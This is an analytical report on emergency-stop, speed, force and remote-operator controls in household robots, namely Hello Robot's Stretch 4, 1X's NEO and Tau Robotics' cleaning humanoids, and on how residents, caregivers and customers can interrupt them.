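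None of the three stop categories describes the run-stop well. The power stays on, as in category 2, but the motors release the joints instead of holding them still. Hello Robot says the robot pauses immediately but doesn't give a stopping distance. With its motors released, the base probably stops quickly on level carpet, but it could roll on a slope, unlike the ROBOTIS robot. Hello Robot tells researchers to use Stretch only on flat surfaces, but a home adapted for a wheelchair may well have a ramp.

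### Speed and force limits

Hello Robot lists top speeds of 60 cm/s for the base, 50 cm/s for the lift and 70 cm/s for the arm. *Hello Robot's latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger* (Wessling, 2026) reports that these are twice the previous model's speeds. Each is at least double the 25 cm/s limit for factory robots in manual mode. If the base drove in the direction the arm was extending, the gripper would move at 1.3 m/s, and a rising lift would bring that to about 1.4 m/s, an adult's walking pace.

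The robot's software probably rules out that extreme. Hello Robot restricts fast driving when the lift is high, because a robot with its weight high up tips over more easily. In Hello Robot's *Server Behaviors*, the company describes a similar limit for an arm that reaches far out. A program on the robot repeats the same steps 100 times a second:

1. It reads the state of the hardware, including positions and motor currents.
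2. Monitoring programs called sentries use those readings to set the highest speed allowed at that moment.
3. The program accepts new movement commands from a person or from other software.
4. A last group of checks can overwrite a command before it reaches the motors, for example by changing the speed to zero if the robot is about to tilt too far.

At full speed the base travels 6 millimetres between one round of checks and the next. Remote operators and researchers' own scripts both send commands through this program, so the speed cap applies to both. During a built-in routine such as docking with the charger, the program rejects movement commands from outside until the routine finishes or somebody cancels it. Until then, a remote user who sees a cat behind the robot can't steer away from it.

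Stretch's firmware also caps the torque of each motor, and a feature called Guarded Contact detects collisions by measuring the current drawn by the base, lift and arm motors. A motor draws more current when it meets resistance. Stretch's main joints have a low gear ratio of about 5:1, so the current is a fairly sensitive measure of outside force. When the motor's effort passes a threshold, the joint goes loose for a moment and usually bounces back a little. This is a protective stop, although Hello Robot gives it no safety rating.

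The threshold is a compromise between detecting contact quickly and avoiding false stops. *Practical guide to guarded contacts*, a post on Hello Robot's forum about an earlier model, shows an arm that stops at about 35 per cent of its maximum current. Another thread, *Arm stops abruptly at "fast" velocity*, explains that fast movements and heavy loads can also push the current past the threshold when the arm has touched nothing. It suggests making the detection less sensitive, but the robot is then slower to detect contact with a person when it is moving fast or carrying a heavy load, which are also the conditions that make a collision worse.

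The lift is the strongest joint, since it has to raise the arm and whatever the gripper is holding. Hello Robot puts its theoretical maximum force at more than 200 newtons (N), about the weight of a 20 kg suitcase. At full strength, the lift could exceed the 140 N that the factory specification allows for lasting contact with a hand. Hello Robot relies on contact detection to stop the lift well before then, but the guides do not give the detection threshold in newtons, so readers cannot compare it with the 140 N limit.

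Tilt detection is the weakest of these protections. Stretch 4 can trigger a run-stop when its body leans too far, if the owner configures it to. On earlier models, Hello Robot left the tilt and cliff stops off by default because they did not work well during normal operation, and it warned users not to rely on them. A stop also does little for a robot that has already begun to fall. Hello Robot tells researchers to keep Stretch 4 at least 3 metres from stairs and ledges, which is more room than a narrow landing has. At top speed, the robot covers that distance in five seconds.

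### Limits that the owner can change

Researchers buy Stretch partly because it is an open platform that they can alter. Hello Robot ships the robot with conservative speed and force settings and warns that users could modify it to move at unsafe speeds and apply unsafe forces. Users can make some changes quickly with the gamepad that comes with the robot. One combination of buttons cycles through speed presets, and another cycles through strength presets, which set how hard the robot may push before contact detection reacts. The robot announces the new preset aloud, which at least alerts other people in the room. Other changes are less visible, because each sentry and final check runs only if a configuration file lists it as enabled.

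A published limit therefore describes the robot as it left the factory. It is evidence about a particular robot in a home only if somebody has checked that robot's settings, preferably by measuring its speed and force. A robot's actual limits can differ from the published ones without anyone being reckless. For example, a researcher might raise the contact threshold because the arm keeps stopping while holding a full kettle, and a colleague might later take the same robot to a volunteer's kitchen. Standard Bots protects its arm's safety settings with a PIN, but the Stretch 4 guides describe no such lock.

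The robot's physical design is harder to undo. Most of the mass sits in the base, the arm slides instead of swinging, and the low gearing lets people push the joints away. Aaron Edsinger, Hello Robot's chief executive, bases his safety case on this design, arguing that the robot stores little energy and so can do less damage when something fails. Stretch 4's kinetic energy partly supports his case. At 46 kg and 60 cm/s, it carries about 8 joules, less than a third of what the 30 kg robot in the earlier example had at walking pace. But Stretch 4 is twice as fast as the previous model, which quadruples the energy even before counting the added weight, and Edsinger told Wessling that safety matters more as a robot gets bigger, stronger and faster.

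### Trials in homes

The rules for using Stretch 4 do not fit ordinary home life. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Hardware Guide* states that the robot is not certified as a consumer device in the United States, the European Union or anywhere else. The safety guide restricts it to research in controlled indoor environments. An experienced researcher must monitor the robot at all times, ready to stop it, and an experienced operator should always keep the run-stop within reach, which in practice means walking beside the robot.

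In the launch announcement, Edsinger calls Stretch 4 "designed specifically to operate safely shoulder-to-shoulder with people", but he told Wessling that the company was still building the safety layer and would not call the robot safety-certified. A light robot with loose joints may well be safer than its rivals, but certification would require evidence of how rarely its safeguards fail, and Hello Robot does not offer any.

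Hello Robot has nevertheless been running pilots with people who have severe mobility impairments. They have fetched drinks, closed blinds and fed themselves by controlling the robot with a phone app. The safety guide tells researchers to operate the robot away from eyes and other sensitive parts of the body, which is hard to reconcile with feeding. A person who cannot lift a spoon may reasonably accept that risk, but they need to know about it.

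The announcement gives no details about who supervised the pilots, how close they stood or how often they stepped in, but accounts of particular trials include some of this information. *The Design of Stretch* (2021) describes household tasks done with the first model, most of them in real homes. When the robot was steered locally, an expert stood next to it with a game controller. Georgena Moran, an early Stretch 4 tester with multiple sclerosis, drove the robot around an aquarium from her home in Portland. Her sisters had travelled to the aquarium, so they were near the robot and could have tapped the button for her.

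Charlie Kemp, the company's other founder, told Wessling that the aim for the coming year was daily use over long periods, and that a version sold as an assistive product would need another redesign. It would be impractical for a researcher to stand next to the robot every day for months. One passage in the safety guide requires only an experienced user who is "present and attentive", and a trained caregiver could fill that role. If the longer pilots work this way, the caregiver is the main safeguard and can't leave the room while the robot moves, so it saves them less effort than it seems to.

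### Stopping the robot without reaching it

Few people have as much experience operating robots at home as Henry Evans. A stroke in 2002 left him quadriplegic and unable to speak. He can turn his head a little and bend his left thumb enough to click one mouse button. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes a week in September 2016 when he used a head tracker and that button to operate a PR2, an older and larger research robot, at home for 22.5 hours over 16 sessions. His wife and main caregiver, Jane Evans, also took part in the study. The University of Washington HCR Lab's *Henry Evans in Washington Post* (2021) reports that the lab worked with Hello Robot on custom controls that let him operate a Stretch. In August 2023, he spent seven days at home testing a wearable interface for a wheeled robot with an arm, according to *Independence in the Home* (2023).

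In IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026), Evans said that he and his caregivers had been testing robots at home for about 15 years. Their first concerns are always where the emergency stop is and how to activate it. "It gets used surprisingly often," he said. He gave no count and didn't separate dangerous movements from false alarms. The remark also covers years of research prototypes, so it isn't a failure rate for Stretch 4. Evans is a partner of Hello Robot and appears in its publicity, but this comment is unflattering to home robots, which makes it more credible. He added that a wheeled robot freezes when stopped, while a two-legged one collapses on whatever is underneath, which could be the patient.

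Evans can't press a button on the head of a 160 cm robot. A caregiver or visitor can, if they are in the room and know that a tap stops the robot and a long press restarts it. Evans types about 15 words a minute, so calling them with a single word takes four seconds, during which the robot can travel 2.4 metres at top speed. The helper would then still have to look up and reach the button.

His other way to stop the robot is through the computer he steers it with. Hello Robot's *Primer* describes the web page for driving Stretch 4, which shows the camera pictures and has a speed selector running from "Slowest" to "Fastest", a run-stop control and three ways of moving the robot. The last column of the table is an inference from how each mode works. The option of stopping by moving the cursor away comes from Hello Robot's *Demo #2*, a guide to the previous model.

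| Mode | How the movement starts | How it ends | If the user's thumb won't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step Actions | One click | By itself, after a fixed distance | The robot finishes the step and stops |
| Press-Release | Pressing and holding the button | Releasing the button | A relaxed thumb stops the robot, a clenched one keeps it going |
| Click-Click | One click | A second click, or moving the cursor off the button | The user can still stop the robot with a head movement |

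Someone with one working thumb can probably stop the robot fastest with the movement button that the cursor is already on. Evans would have to steer the cursor across the screen to reach the run-stop control on the page. Press-Release resembles the enabling device on a factory pendant, but it lacks the third position that stops the machine when a hand clenches. This is a serious gap for a user with muscle spasms. Moving in small steps at a low speed avoids most of the problem but takes many more clicks.

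A stop command from the web page also takes a much longer path than a tap of the run-stop button on the robot's head. It goes from the user's browser over a network link to a second browser on the robot, then through several layers of robot software to the motors. During a continuous movement, the user's browser repeats its speed command every 25 milliseconds, so the robot could detect a dropped connection almost at once by checking whether the commands have stopped. The data sheet lists watchdogs that run 100 times a second but doesn't specify what each one monitors. In its programming guide, Hello Robot warns developers that a runaway speed command can cause harm and advises them to add their own watchdog.

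Hello Robot's *Stretch Mobile Teleop* specifies that only one browser can connect at a time, so a relative can't keep the same page open on a phone as a second stop button. While Evans drives, anyone else who wants to stop the robot has to walk up to it or have another control in hand, such as the gamepad.

People who can speak can also control Stretch by voice. AI Directory describes Keith Platt, a Hello Robot board member who became quadriplegic in 2021 and sends Stretch around his home with a voice-controlled phone app. If the app responds to "stop" as readily as to a destination, Platt can interrupt the robot without moving a cursor, though loud music or a poor connection could still block the command.

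Factory rules did not have to address a user who can't restart the robot himself. Evans calls Stretch 4 his only means of interacting with his physical environment, but if a visitor taps the run-stop and leaves, he can't hold the button down for two seconds to restart the robot. A reset in the web page would let him do it himself. It would also let a remote operator undo a stop that somebody in the room had made for good reason, unless the software could distinguish the resident from the operator. Hello Robot could allow remote resets only by users the household has authorised, and show them the area around the robot first.

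## 1X's NEO: what the owner can allow, limit and interrupt

NEO is a two-legged humanoid robot made by 1X for household chores. It stands 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. The owner can decide when a remote operator may control it and which rooms are off limits. How the owner can stop it mid-movement is much less clear, because 1X's feature list, specifications and pre-order terms don't mention a stop control.

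### An Expert session from start to finish

NEO works on its own by default, according to 1X's *NEO*, the robot's product page. A neural network called Redwood uses camera images and an instruction to control the arms and legs together. For a chore Redwood hasn't learned, the owner can book an Expert, who guides the robot remotely. Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’* quotes 1X describing Experts as "1X employees physically present in the USA".

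Early owners will probably need Experts for most real housework. According to Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. 1X's product page also shows NEO putting away dishes by itself, but gives laundry as an example of a job for an Expert. When the Wall Street Journal tried the robot in October 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X regards this remote work as a short-term arrangement that helps NEO become autonomous.

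A session begins in the phone app. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes a setting for the hours when operators may take control, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* mentions a list of operator tasks that the owner can configure.

1X describes only one form of consent, which the owner gives by booking the session. Robots in Life's *1X NEO*, an anonymous directory entry, describes a second step in which the owner approves each connection. The entry is weak evidence, because it also lists an older computer for NEO than 1X does. A second step would matter to an owner who books a session and forgets that the grandchildren will be visiting then. Neither step requires consent from anyone else in the home, such as the grandchildren or a babysitter who has never seen the app.

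Rings around NEO's ears light up while an Expert controls the robot remotely, according to a 1X statement reported in Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. The same rings show the battery level and whether NEO is paying attention. The product page doesn't explain the colours or patterns, so a visitor who sees a glowing ring has to guess what it means.

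While working, the Expert sees through the two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head. Nobody could balance a two-legged robot with 75 joints by hand, so NEO's software presumably keeps it upright while the Expert directs the arms and chooses where to walk. That would make Expert Mode a form of shared control. 1X describes the role more vaguely, saying in one place that an Expert "guides" NEO and in another that an Expert "can remotely supervise its actions".

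1X doesn't describe how a session ends. Ending one is simple when the chore is finished, but if the permitted hours run out while NEO is carrying a stack of plates, disconnecting the Expert immediately could be worse than letting them work past the limit. The software could instead carry the plates to the nearest table, if Redwood has learned how.

### Controlling access and controlling motion

Most of NEO's documented controls concern access or privacy, and they take effect before the robot moves. Access controls determine who may drive the robot and when, while motion controls change what the motors do, for example by slowing an arm or keeping the robot out of a room.

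| Owner's control | Source | What it limits | Effect on a movement already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an Expert, or never booking one | 1X | Access | None described |
| Permitted hours | Ynetnews | Access | None described |
| Task list for Experts | Road to VR | Access, by type of chore | None described |
| No-go zones | Oitzman | Motion, but only where NEO may go | Should keep NEO from crossing the boundary |
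| Blurring people | Oitzman | What the Expert sees | None |
| Masking conversations | Robots in Life | What the Expert hears | None |
| Opting out of some data collection | BGR | What 1X collects or shares | None |
| Chore schedule in the app | 1X | When NEO's own software starts work | None described |

No-go zones come closest to a safety control. Parents could use one to keep NEO out of a nursery, even if an Expert tries to send it in. Oitzman describes the zones as places where the robot will never go, but Ynetnews describes them as rooms that it may not enter under remote control. If the limit applies only to remote control, NEO could still walk into the nursery on its own.

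1X hasn't explained how the software enforces the zones either. If only the planner applies a zone, it might not stop an Expert from steering NEO into it. The zones also depend on NEO locating itself correctly. Even a perfect zone doesn't limit NEO's speed or force in the rooms it is allowed to enter, where it will meet people.

Blurring can make NEO less safe, because an Expert who sees a child's face blurred may not notice that the child is looking the other way. Masking conversations could be worse, if NEO has that feature, because the mask might remove a shout of "stop" before the Expert hears it. 1X could solve both problems by blurring only the features that identify a person and always letting certain words through, but it hasn't published this much detail.

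1X's legal documents add little about privacy. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the website, orders and job applications, but not video from the robot or what an Expert may record. This is a large omission, given that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that the company can't improve NEO without customers' data.

### Stopping NEO in the middle of a movement

The features and specifications on 1X's product page don't mention a physical stop button, a spoken stop command or a speed setting. They also don't describe what NEO does when it loses its connection. The order page lists the same specifications, and 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) don't cover Experts or how to stop the robot. 1X shows customers its Terms of Sale only when it invites them to buy.

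NEO may well have all of these controls. 1X employees test it in their own homes, and they probably have a quick way to halt it. But someone who pays the $200 deposit can't learn from these documents whether NEO has a stop button, where it is or what the legs do when someone presses it.

A spoken stop is the most likely of the four. 1X promises that people can use all of NEO's features by talking to it, which presumably includes interrupting a chore. Speech recognition would have to process the word before Redwood or another program could change the robot's movement. Segal (2025) reports in the company profile *1X* that the language model that interpreted commands ran outside the robot, which would make a spoken stop depend on the internet. 1X's product page now lists a built-in language model, so a spoken stop may no longer need a connection.

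According to Oitzman, NEO also tries to recognise when someone is addressing it, and responds only when appropriate. This is sensible at the dinner table, where people often say "stop" to each other. In an emergency, however, the software could wrongly ignore a frightened person, who may shout without facing the robot or using its name. A safer design would treat any loud "stop" as meant for NEO, even though this would cause some needless pauses.

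The app lets owners manage the chore schedule, communicate through the robot, monitor it "and more". Cancelling tomorrow's vacuuming falls under managing the schedule. The description doesn't cover whether the owner can end a chore that is already running, or whether NEO then freezes, puts down what it is holding or finishes the step.

A lost connection need not be dangerous in itself. Segal reports that Redwood runs entirely on the robot's own computer and works offline, so NEO should be able to stay upright when the Expert loses the video feed. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) likewise states that the on-board computer handles "safety-critical functions" without heavy use of the cloud. Those functions therefore don't depend on the household Wi-Fi, but they do depend on the computer that also runs the neural network, and 1X mentions no separate monitor that would take over if it froze.

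1X must choose what NEO does when the connection drops, and no option is obviously right. Standing still works in the middle of a room, but not when NEO has one hand on a closing oven door. It makes little sense to let Redwood finish the job if the owner called an Expert because Redwood couldn't do it. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, so it could also switch networks to restore the Expert's view. An internet failure may also cut off the owner's app, unless the phone can reach the robot directly.

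### If the owner and the Expert disagree

If the controls work as reported, the owner's settings prevent an Expert from connecting outside the permitted hours or sending NEO into a forbidden room. 1X has published no rule about whose command NEO follows if the owner and the Expert give conflicting ones during a session.

Suppose an Expert is using NEO's arm to reach past a vase and dust a shelf, and the owner wants the arm to stop. The owner can speak to NEO, but 1X doesn't state whether the voice interface stays active while an Expert is operating the robot. The owner can also ask the Expert to stop, but the Expert may not hear. A command in the app might end the session immediately, or it might wait until the current task finishes. A latching emergency stop button would let the owner stop the arm without depending on the voice interface, the Expert or the app.

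The remote operator may also be the owner. 1X advertises that customers can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with the app and a virtual-reality headset. If the owner drives it from a hotel, the person in danger is whoever stayed at home, perhaps a partner or cleaner with no account in the app. A stop command from anyone near the robot should therefore override the remote operator, even when the operator is the owner.

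### The body as the main protection

1X's published case for NEO's safety rests mostly on the robot's body. NEO is light for its height, a flexible plastic lattice cushions it from head to toe, and a knitted suit covers the joints so that no one can get a finger caught in an elbow. These protections don't depend on anyone pressing a button or paying attention, and they work the same way whether Redwood or an Expert is in control.

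The motors move the joints by pulling on tendons, which are braided cords. Segal explains that the company's founders rejected the usual high-ratio gears because of their friction and reflected inertia, the extra resistance to movement that a motor adds to a joint through its gears. It follows

J_joint = N² × J_motor

where J_motor is the rotational inertia of the motor's spinning part, N is the gear ratio and J_joint is the inertia that somebody feels when they push the joint. With a ratio of 100:1, the motor's inertia counts 10,000 times over. At 5:1, the ratio in Stretch's main joints, it counts 25 times. A low-inertia arm does less harm in the first instant of a collision and gives way more easily afterwards. 1X rates NEO's "backdrivability" at 95 per cent, presumably meaning that little of a push is lost to friction, but it doesn't define the measure or list a gear ratio.

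The only injury figure in the specifications is "HIC <250". iFixit, a repair site, spells this out as the Head Injury Criterion, a measure that car makers use in crash tests:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

Here a(t) is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the interval in seconds, and the maximum is taken over all short intervals during the impact. US crash rules allow a score of up to 700 for a dummy of an average-sized man and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old, so a score below 250 is below both limits.

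1X doesn't give the speed of the impact or say which part of NEO hit the head, so the published HIC figure could describe a very dangerous robot or a very gentle one. If the padding behaves like a spring, the acceleration rises in proportion to speed while the duration stays the same, so HIC grows with speed to the power of 2.5. A robot that scored 250 at NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m/s would score about 10,000 at NEO's listed running speed of 6.2 m/s. If 1X measured 250 at the running speed, a collision at walking speed would score only about 6.

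NEO's other speeds are just as far from a household limit. 1X lists 8.0 m/s for the hands, 32 times the factory limit for manual mode. At that speed a hand covers 80 cm in a tenth of a second, before anyone could react. If the hand and forearm had an effective mass of 1 kg, they would strike with 32 joules of kinetic energy, slightly more than the whole robot has when it walks. At a run, NEO has nearly 20 times its walking energy and travels more than 6 metres in the one second a person takes to respond.

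1X publishes no separate, lower speed limit for NEO indoors, though it seems unlikely that the company would let the robot run through a customer's kitchen. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes a robot that "moves slowly", and Gadget Review gives a top speed of 7.5 mph, about half of 1X's figure. A robot that usually moves slowly may still be able to move fast. Under 1X's pre-order terms, the specifications are only a "general illustration" of the product, with no warranty that the robot will match them.

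NEO's strength also weakens the case. According to its specifications, the 30 kg robot can lift 70 kg and carry 25 kg. Lifting 70 kg takes about 685 N, almost five times the 140 N that the factory specification allows for lasting contact with a hand. NEO presumably needs its legs and back to lift that much, and one arm has a payload of about 8 kg, or 80 N. Covered joints keep fingers out of the robot, but they don't protect a hand caught between NEO and the worktop.

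A heavy load can also make a collision more dangerous. Carrying 25 kg, NEO has 83 per cent more kinetic energy at the same walking speed, and the first thing to hit a person may be the corner of a crate rather than the robot's padding. Road to VR reports that Børnich has said NEO can't pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp. That would rule out some of the worst accidents, but the rule is hard to apply when NEO unloads a dishwasher, where knives are mixed with other cutlery. 1X doesn't explain whether the software enforces the rule or Experts are expected to follow it.

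Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's newer tendon-driven hands have touch sensing and force control, which should help the robot hold a glass without breaking it and could help it detect a trapped finger. Vargas adds that good hardware also needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

Padding protects people least when the robot falls. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of its trial, in which NEO "nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher" and took two minutes to fold a shirt. A robot can therefore work slowly and still lose its balance. If NEO landed on a toddler, a soft surface would spread the blow, but the toddler would still be under 30 kg of robot. Cutting NEO's power is also a risky way to stop it, because it has to keep its balance.

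A human operator was controlling NEO when it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, so human judgement wasn't enough to prevent it. Pushing the door shut pushes the robot backwards, and an operator in a headset probably can't feel that. The balancing software has to compensate for a force caused by the operator's decision. One near-fall in one demonstration is little evidence of how often this happens, and 1X has since changed the robot. The company has not published a fall rate.

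Gizmodo reports that Børnich compared NEO's early mistakes to the flawed pictures that image generators produce, and that he expects customers to accept work that is good enough. That standard is reasonable for folding shirts but poor for avoiding falls, because the owner can't undo a fall.

### How many NEOs are in customers' homes

Apparently no NEO had reached a paying customer by early November 2026, and there is no published count for December. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November and noted Børnich's promise that robots would enter homes before the end of the year. The only home use Koetsier describes is by employees, who had put rejected NEO heads on their shelves to control televisions and other devices.

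Segal's profile states that 1X "has started initial consumer deployments", but it was last updated in September 2025, a month before pre-orders opened. The phrase probably refers to an earlier version of NEO, which the profile says 1X placed with its own staff and early test users.

1X took 10,000 pre-orders in five days, and its factory in Hayward, California, can build 10,000 robots a year. Neither figure is the number of robots delivered. The deposits were refundable, and the pre-order terms put customers on a waiting list without promising a delivery date.

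Actual production was much lower in the spring. By the end of April 2026, the Hayward factory had made 17,000 motors. That is enough for about 230 robots if each of NEO's 75 joints has its own motor, or about 550 if the 44 hand joints use a different type. 1X was giving its employees priority so that they could test NEO at home, and it told customers that some would receive their robots in 2026 and others later.

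In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the first private deliveries were due by the end of the year. Humanoid.guide's *1X opens California factory, aims for 10,000 Neo humanoid units* noted that it was still unclear how many consumers the first shipments would reach. Even if 1X kept its promise by delivering some robots since early November, their owners would have had only a few weeks to learn how NEO responds when they tell it to stop.

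## Tau Robotics in San Francisco: a remote worker drives while the customer is home

Tau Robotics cleans homes in San Francisco with humanoid robots, and a remote operator controls each robot during the visit. Tau opened the service in late July 2026 at $30 an hour. By early November it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), and the price had risen to $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots or $100 for a single visit. Tau's customers have therefore already had a remotely operated humanoid in their homes, which few if any of NEO's buyers have.

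Tau's staff bring the robot to the customer's home. It is about 1.4 m tall, with 3D-printed claws for hands and antennae on its head that link it to Tau's headquarters. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, builds the body and Tau designs the cameras, claws and on-board computer.

### How the operator and the software divide the work

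The operator works at Tau's site in San Francisco and sees the home through virtual-reality goggles. The operator performs the movements for tasks such as making beds and folding laundry, and sensors transmit them to the robot, which copies them. Software helps with balance and motor control. When the operator reaches for a cup at the back of a counter, for example, the software presumably shifts the robot's weight so that the outstretched arm doesn't pull it over. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, describes this as joint control "by a human operator and AI".

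Accounts differ on how much the operator does. Tau promises on its website that one trained operator will control the robot during the visit. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians who supervise the AI and step in when the robot gets stuck, though Koch adds that people mostly direct where it vacuums. Tau co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl later told MIT Technology Review that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help.

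A remote worker who is driving a robot has to keep watching, because otherwise the robot does nothing useful. But a worker who only supervises can lose focus for ten minutes without any visible consequence, until a problem occurs and there is only a second or two to notice it and take over. If Tau's robots now vacuum by themselves, the operator may be least prepared to stop them while they vacuum.

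Because the robot copies the operator's movements, an operator's sneeze or flinch may also move the robot's arms in a customer's kitchen. An enabling device in each of the operator's hands would reduce this risk. Tau may already use something similar, but this isn't in the news coverage.

### Which mistakes a person can correct

An operator can correct mistakes that take several seconds to develop and are visible on camera. If the robot heads for the wrong room or a child wanders towards it, the operator has time to redirect the robot. Min (2026) reports in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home for €26* that Tau's robots also move chairs, laundry baskets and small tables. An operator can check that a table has no lamp on it before moving it.

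Other mistakes are over before a remote operator can respond. If the operator reacted as fast as the men in Helander's experiment, in 0.25 to 0.4 seconds, and the network added an assumed 0.3 seconds, the response would reach the robot 0.55 to 0.7 seconds after the mistake began. By then, a glass that the robot's elbow nudged off a 90 cm counter would already have hit the floor, because it takes only 0.43 seconds to fall that far.

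The robot can also lose its balance too quickly for the operator to help. If it starts to tip and does nothing to correct itself, it behaves roughly like a pendulum standing on its end, and its lean grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

Here θ₀ is the lean at the start, t is the time in seconds, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and h is the height in metres of the robot's centre of mass above its ankles. With h = 0.7 m, a plausible figure for a robot of this height, a lean of 2° grows to about 14° in 0.7 seconds. By then the centre of mass is 17 cm in front of the ankles, probably beyond the toes, and only a quick step can prevent a fall. The software has to start that step well before the operator's first command arrives.

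Tammie Siew, a customer whom Min interviewed, said that the robot "stumbles a little bit". Recovering from a stumble can be dangerous to people nearby. An interviewee in Scientific American explains that a falling robot must accelerate its leg very fast and hard to get it in front in time, and calls the energy this takes unsafe. A cap on the operator's driving speed wouldn't limit that acceleration.

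The operator can protect the robot's balance better by avoiding hazards than by reacting to a fall, which they would have no time to stop. Koch told CBS News that the robot can't walk upstairs by itself. The operator can refuse a steep staircase, or pick up a toy car before the robot steps on it.

Operators also miss some mistakes that develop slowly. A reporter for MIT Technology Review booked a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A second cleaning went more smoothly, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. An operator has minutes to notice a dripping tap, but this one couldn't have heard it because Tau disables the robot's microphones.

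### What the operator sees and has to attend to

Tau mounts the cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, so they mostly show the work in front of it. Someone standing behind the robot is probably out of view, and could be in the way when it steps back from the sink.

A small child can be out of view even in front of the robot. Suppose, for illustration, that the head camera is 1.3 m above the floor, points straight ahead and sees up to 45° downwards. At a distance of d metres, it shows only what is higher than 1.3 − d metres. An 80 cm toddler less than half a metre away would be completely out of view, and probably within reach of the robot's arms. A wider lens would shrink this gap. Tilting the camera down would bring the child back into view but cut off part of the room. A wrist camera might also show the child, if the operator is watching its feed.

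The operator is also busy cleaning. In Beauchamp's experiment, people were slower when they had a second task and when movement appeared at the edge of their vision. Both conditions are normal for someone scrubbing a sink through a headset while the customer walks in from the side. Beauchamp's participants were in the same room as the arm, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a remote operator would do.

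A lower top speed would probably make the operator's job easier, as it did for the drivers in Rea's obstacle course. Newsroom America describes Tau's robots as thorough but slow. They may be slow because of a speed limit or because the work is difficult. If the difficulty of the work is the only reason, an arm could still move fast when the operator does.

Tau currently assigns each robot one operator for the whole visit, who can learn the layout of the apartment and remember that a cat went under the sofa. Tau may not keep this arrangement. Koch told CBS News that he hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027 and to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) recommends looking for the point at which operators monitor more visits than they drive. An operator with four robots could give each one only 15 seconds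 of attention per minute, and would spend part of that time working out what is happening in the room.

### What happens if the customer shouts "stop"

Shouting "stop" probably won't stop the robot, because its microphones are off. The operator can talk to the customer through a speaker on the robot but can't hear the reply, and the robot's software can't respond to the shout either. Keeping the microphones off protects the household's privacy, but it also removes the quickest warning a frightened person can give.

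The Gadgeteer reports that Tau's terms require an adult to be at home throughout the visit and allow anyone present, including guests and babysitters, to stop it at any point. But The Gadgeteer doesn't explain how someone tells Tau to stop, or how soon the robot then stands still. Its article and the reports by KTVU and CBS News mention no stop button, app control or telephone line for this purpose, and no way for the customer to adjust the robot's speed. Tau may offer some of these, and the staff who deliver the robot may explain them.

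Without a dedicated control, a customer would have to improvise. The table lists things they could try, inferred from how the service works.

| What the customer does | How it could help | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shouts | Other people in the home may hear | The operator can't |
| Waves or holds up a hand | The operator may see it on camera | The customer is behind the robot, or the operator is looking at the claws |
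| Telephones Tau | Someone at the company can alert the operator | Getting through may take half a minute or more |
| Walks away | The customer is out of reach | It doesn't help a person who is trapped or can't move quickly |
| Grabs the robot | It might hold back an arm | The robot may pinch the customer or fall on them |

The fee may also make customers hesitate to stop the robot. Under the original terms, anyone who ended a visit lost the $30 unless Tau decided to refund it. If the same rule applies to the new prices, stopping a single visit could cost $100. A customer who sees a claw close to a vase has to consider whether protecting the vase is worth losing the fee. ISO's rules for emergency stops are meant to prevent this kind of hesitation. Tau could fix this by letting customers pause the robot for free and charging only if they end the visit.

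Customers have clearer control before the robot arrives. It stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless they opt in, and they can mark any other room, area or object as off limits. KTVU quotes Tau as saying that the operator receives these instructions beforehand and keeps the robot out of excluded areas. The limits therefore seem to depend on the operator remembering them, and Tau doesn't mention software that would stop the robot if the operator forgot.

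The customer is probably safest in an off-limits room with the door closed, but can't see the robot from there and so can't warn the operator about anything. Tau's terms require an adult to be present but, according to The Gadgeteer, not to supervise, so the adult is only an occasional safeguard. Siew told Min that she was willing to read a book or do some work while the robot cleaned. With two robots in different rooms, even an attentive customer can watch only one.

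A handheld wireless stop button, like the one for Care-O-bot 4, would let the customer interrupt the robot from anywhere in the apartment without relying on the operator to notice. Until customers have one, they could agree on a hand signal with the operator at the start of the visit. The operator can confirm through the speaker that they have seen the signal.

### Ken Goldberg's warning and Tau's answer

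Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned CBS News that humanoid robots look nimble but are "actually quite heavy". "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said. The robots can fall over, and they may thrash around while getting up and hit anyone close by. A standing robot may pinch a person who tries to pick it up.

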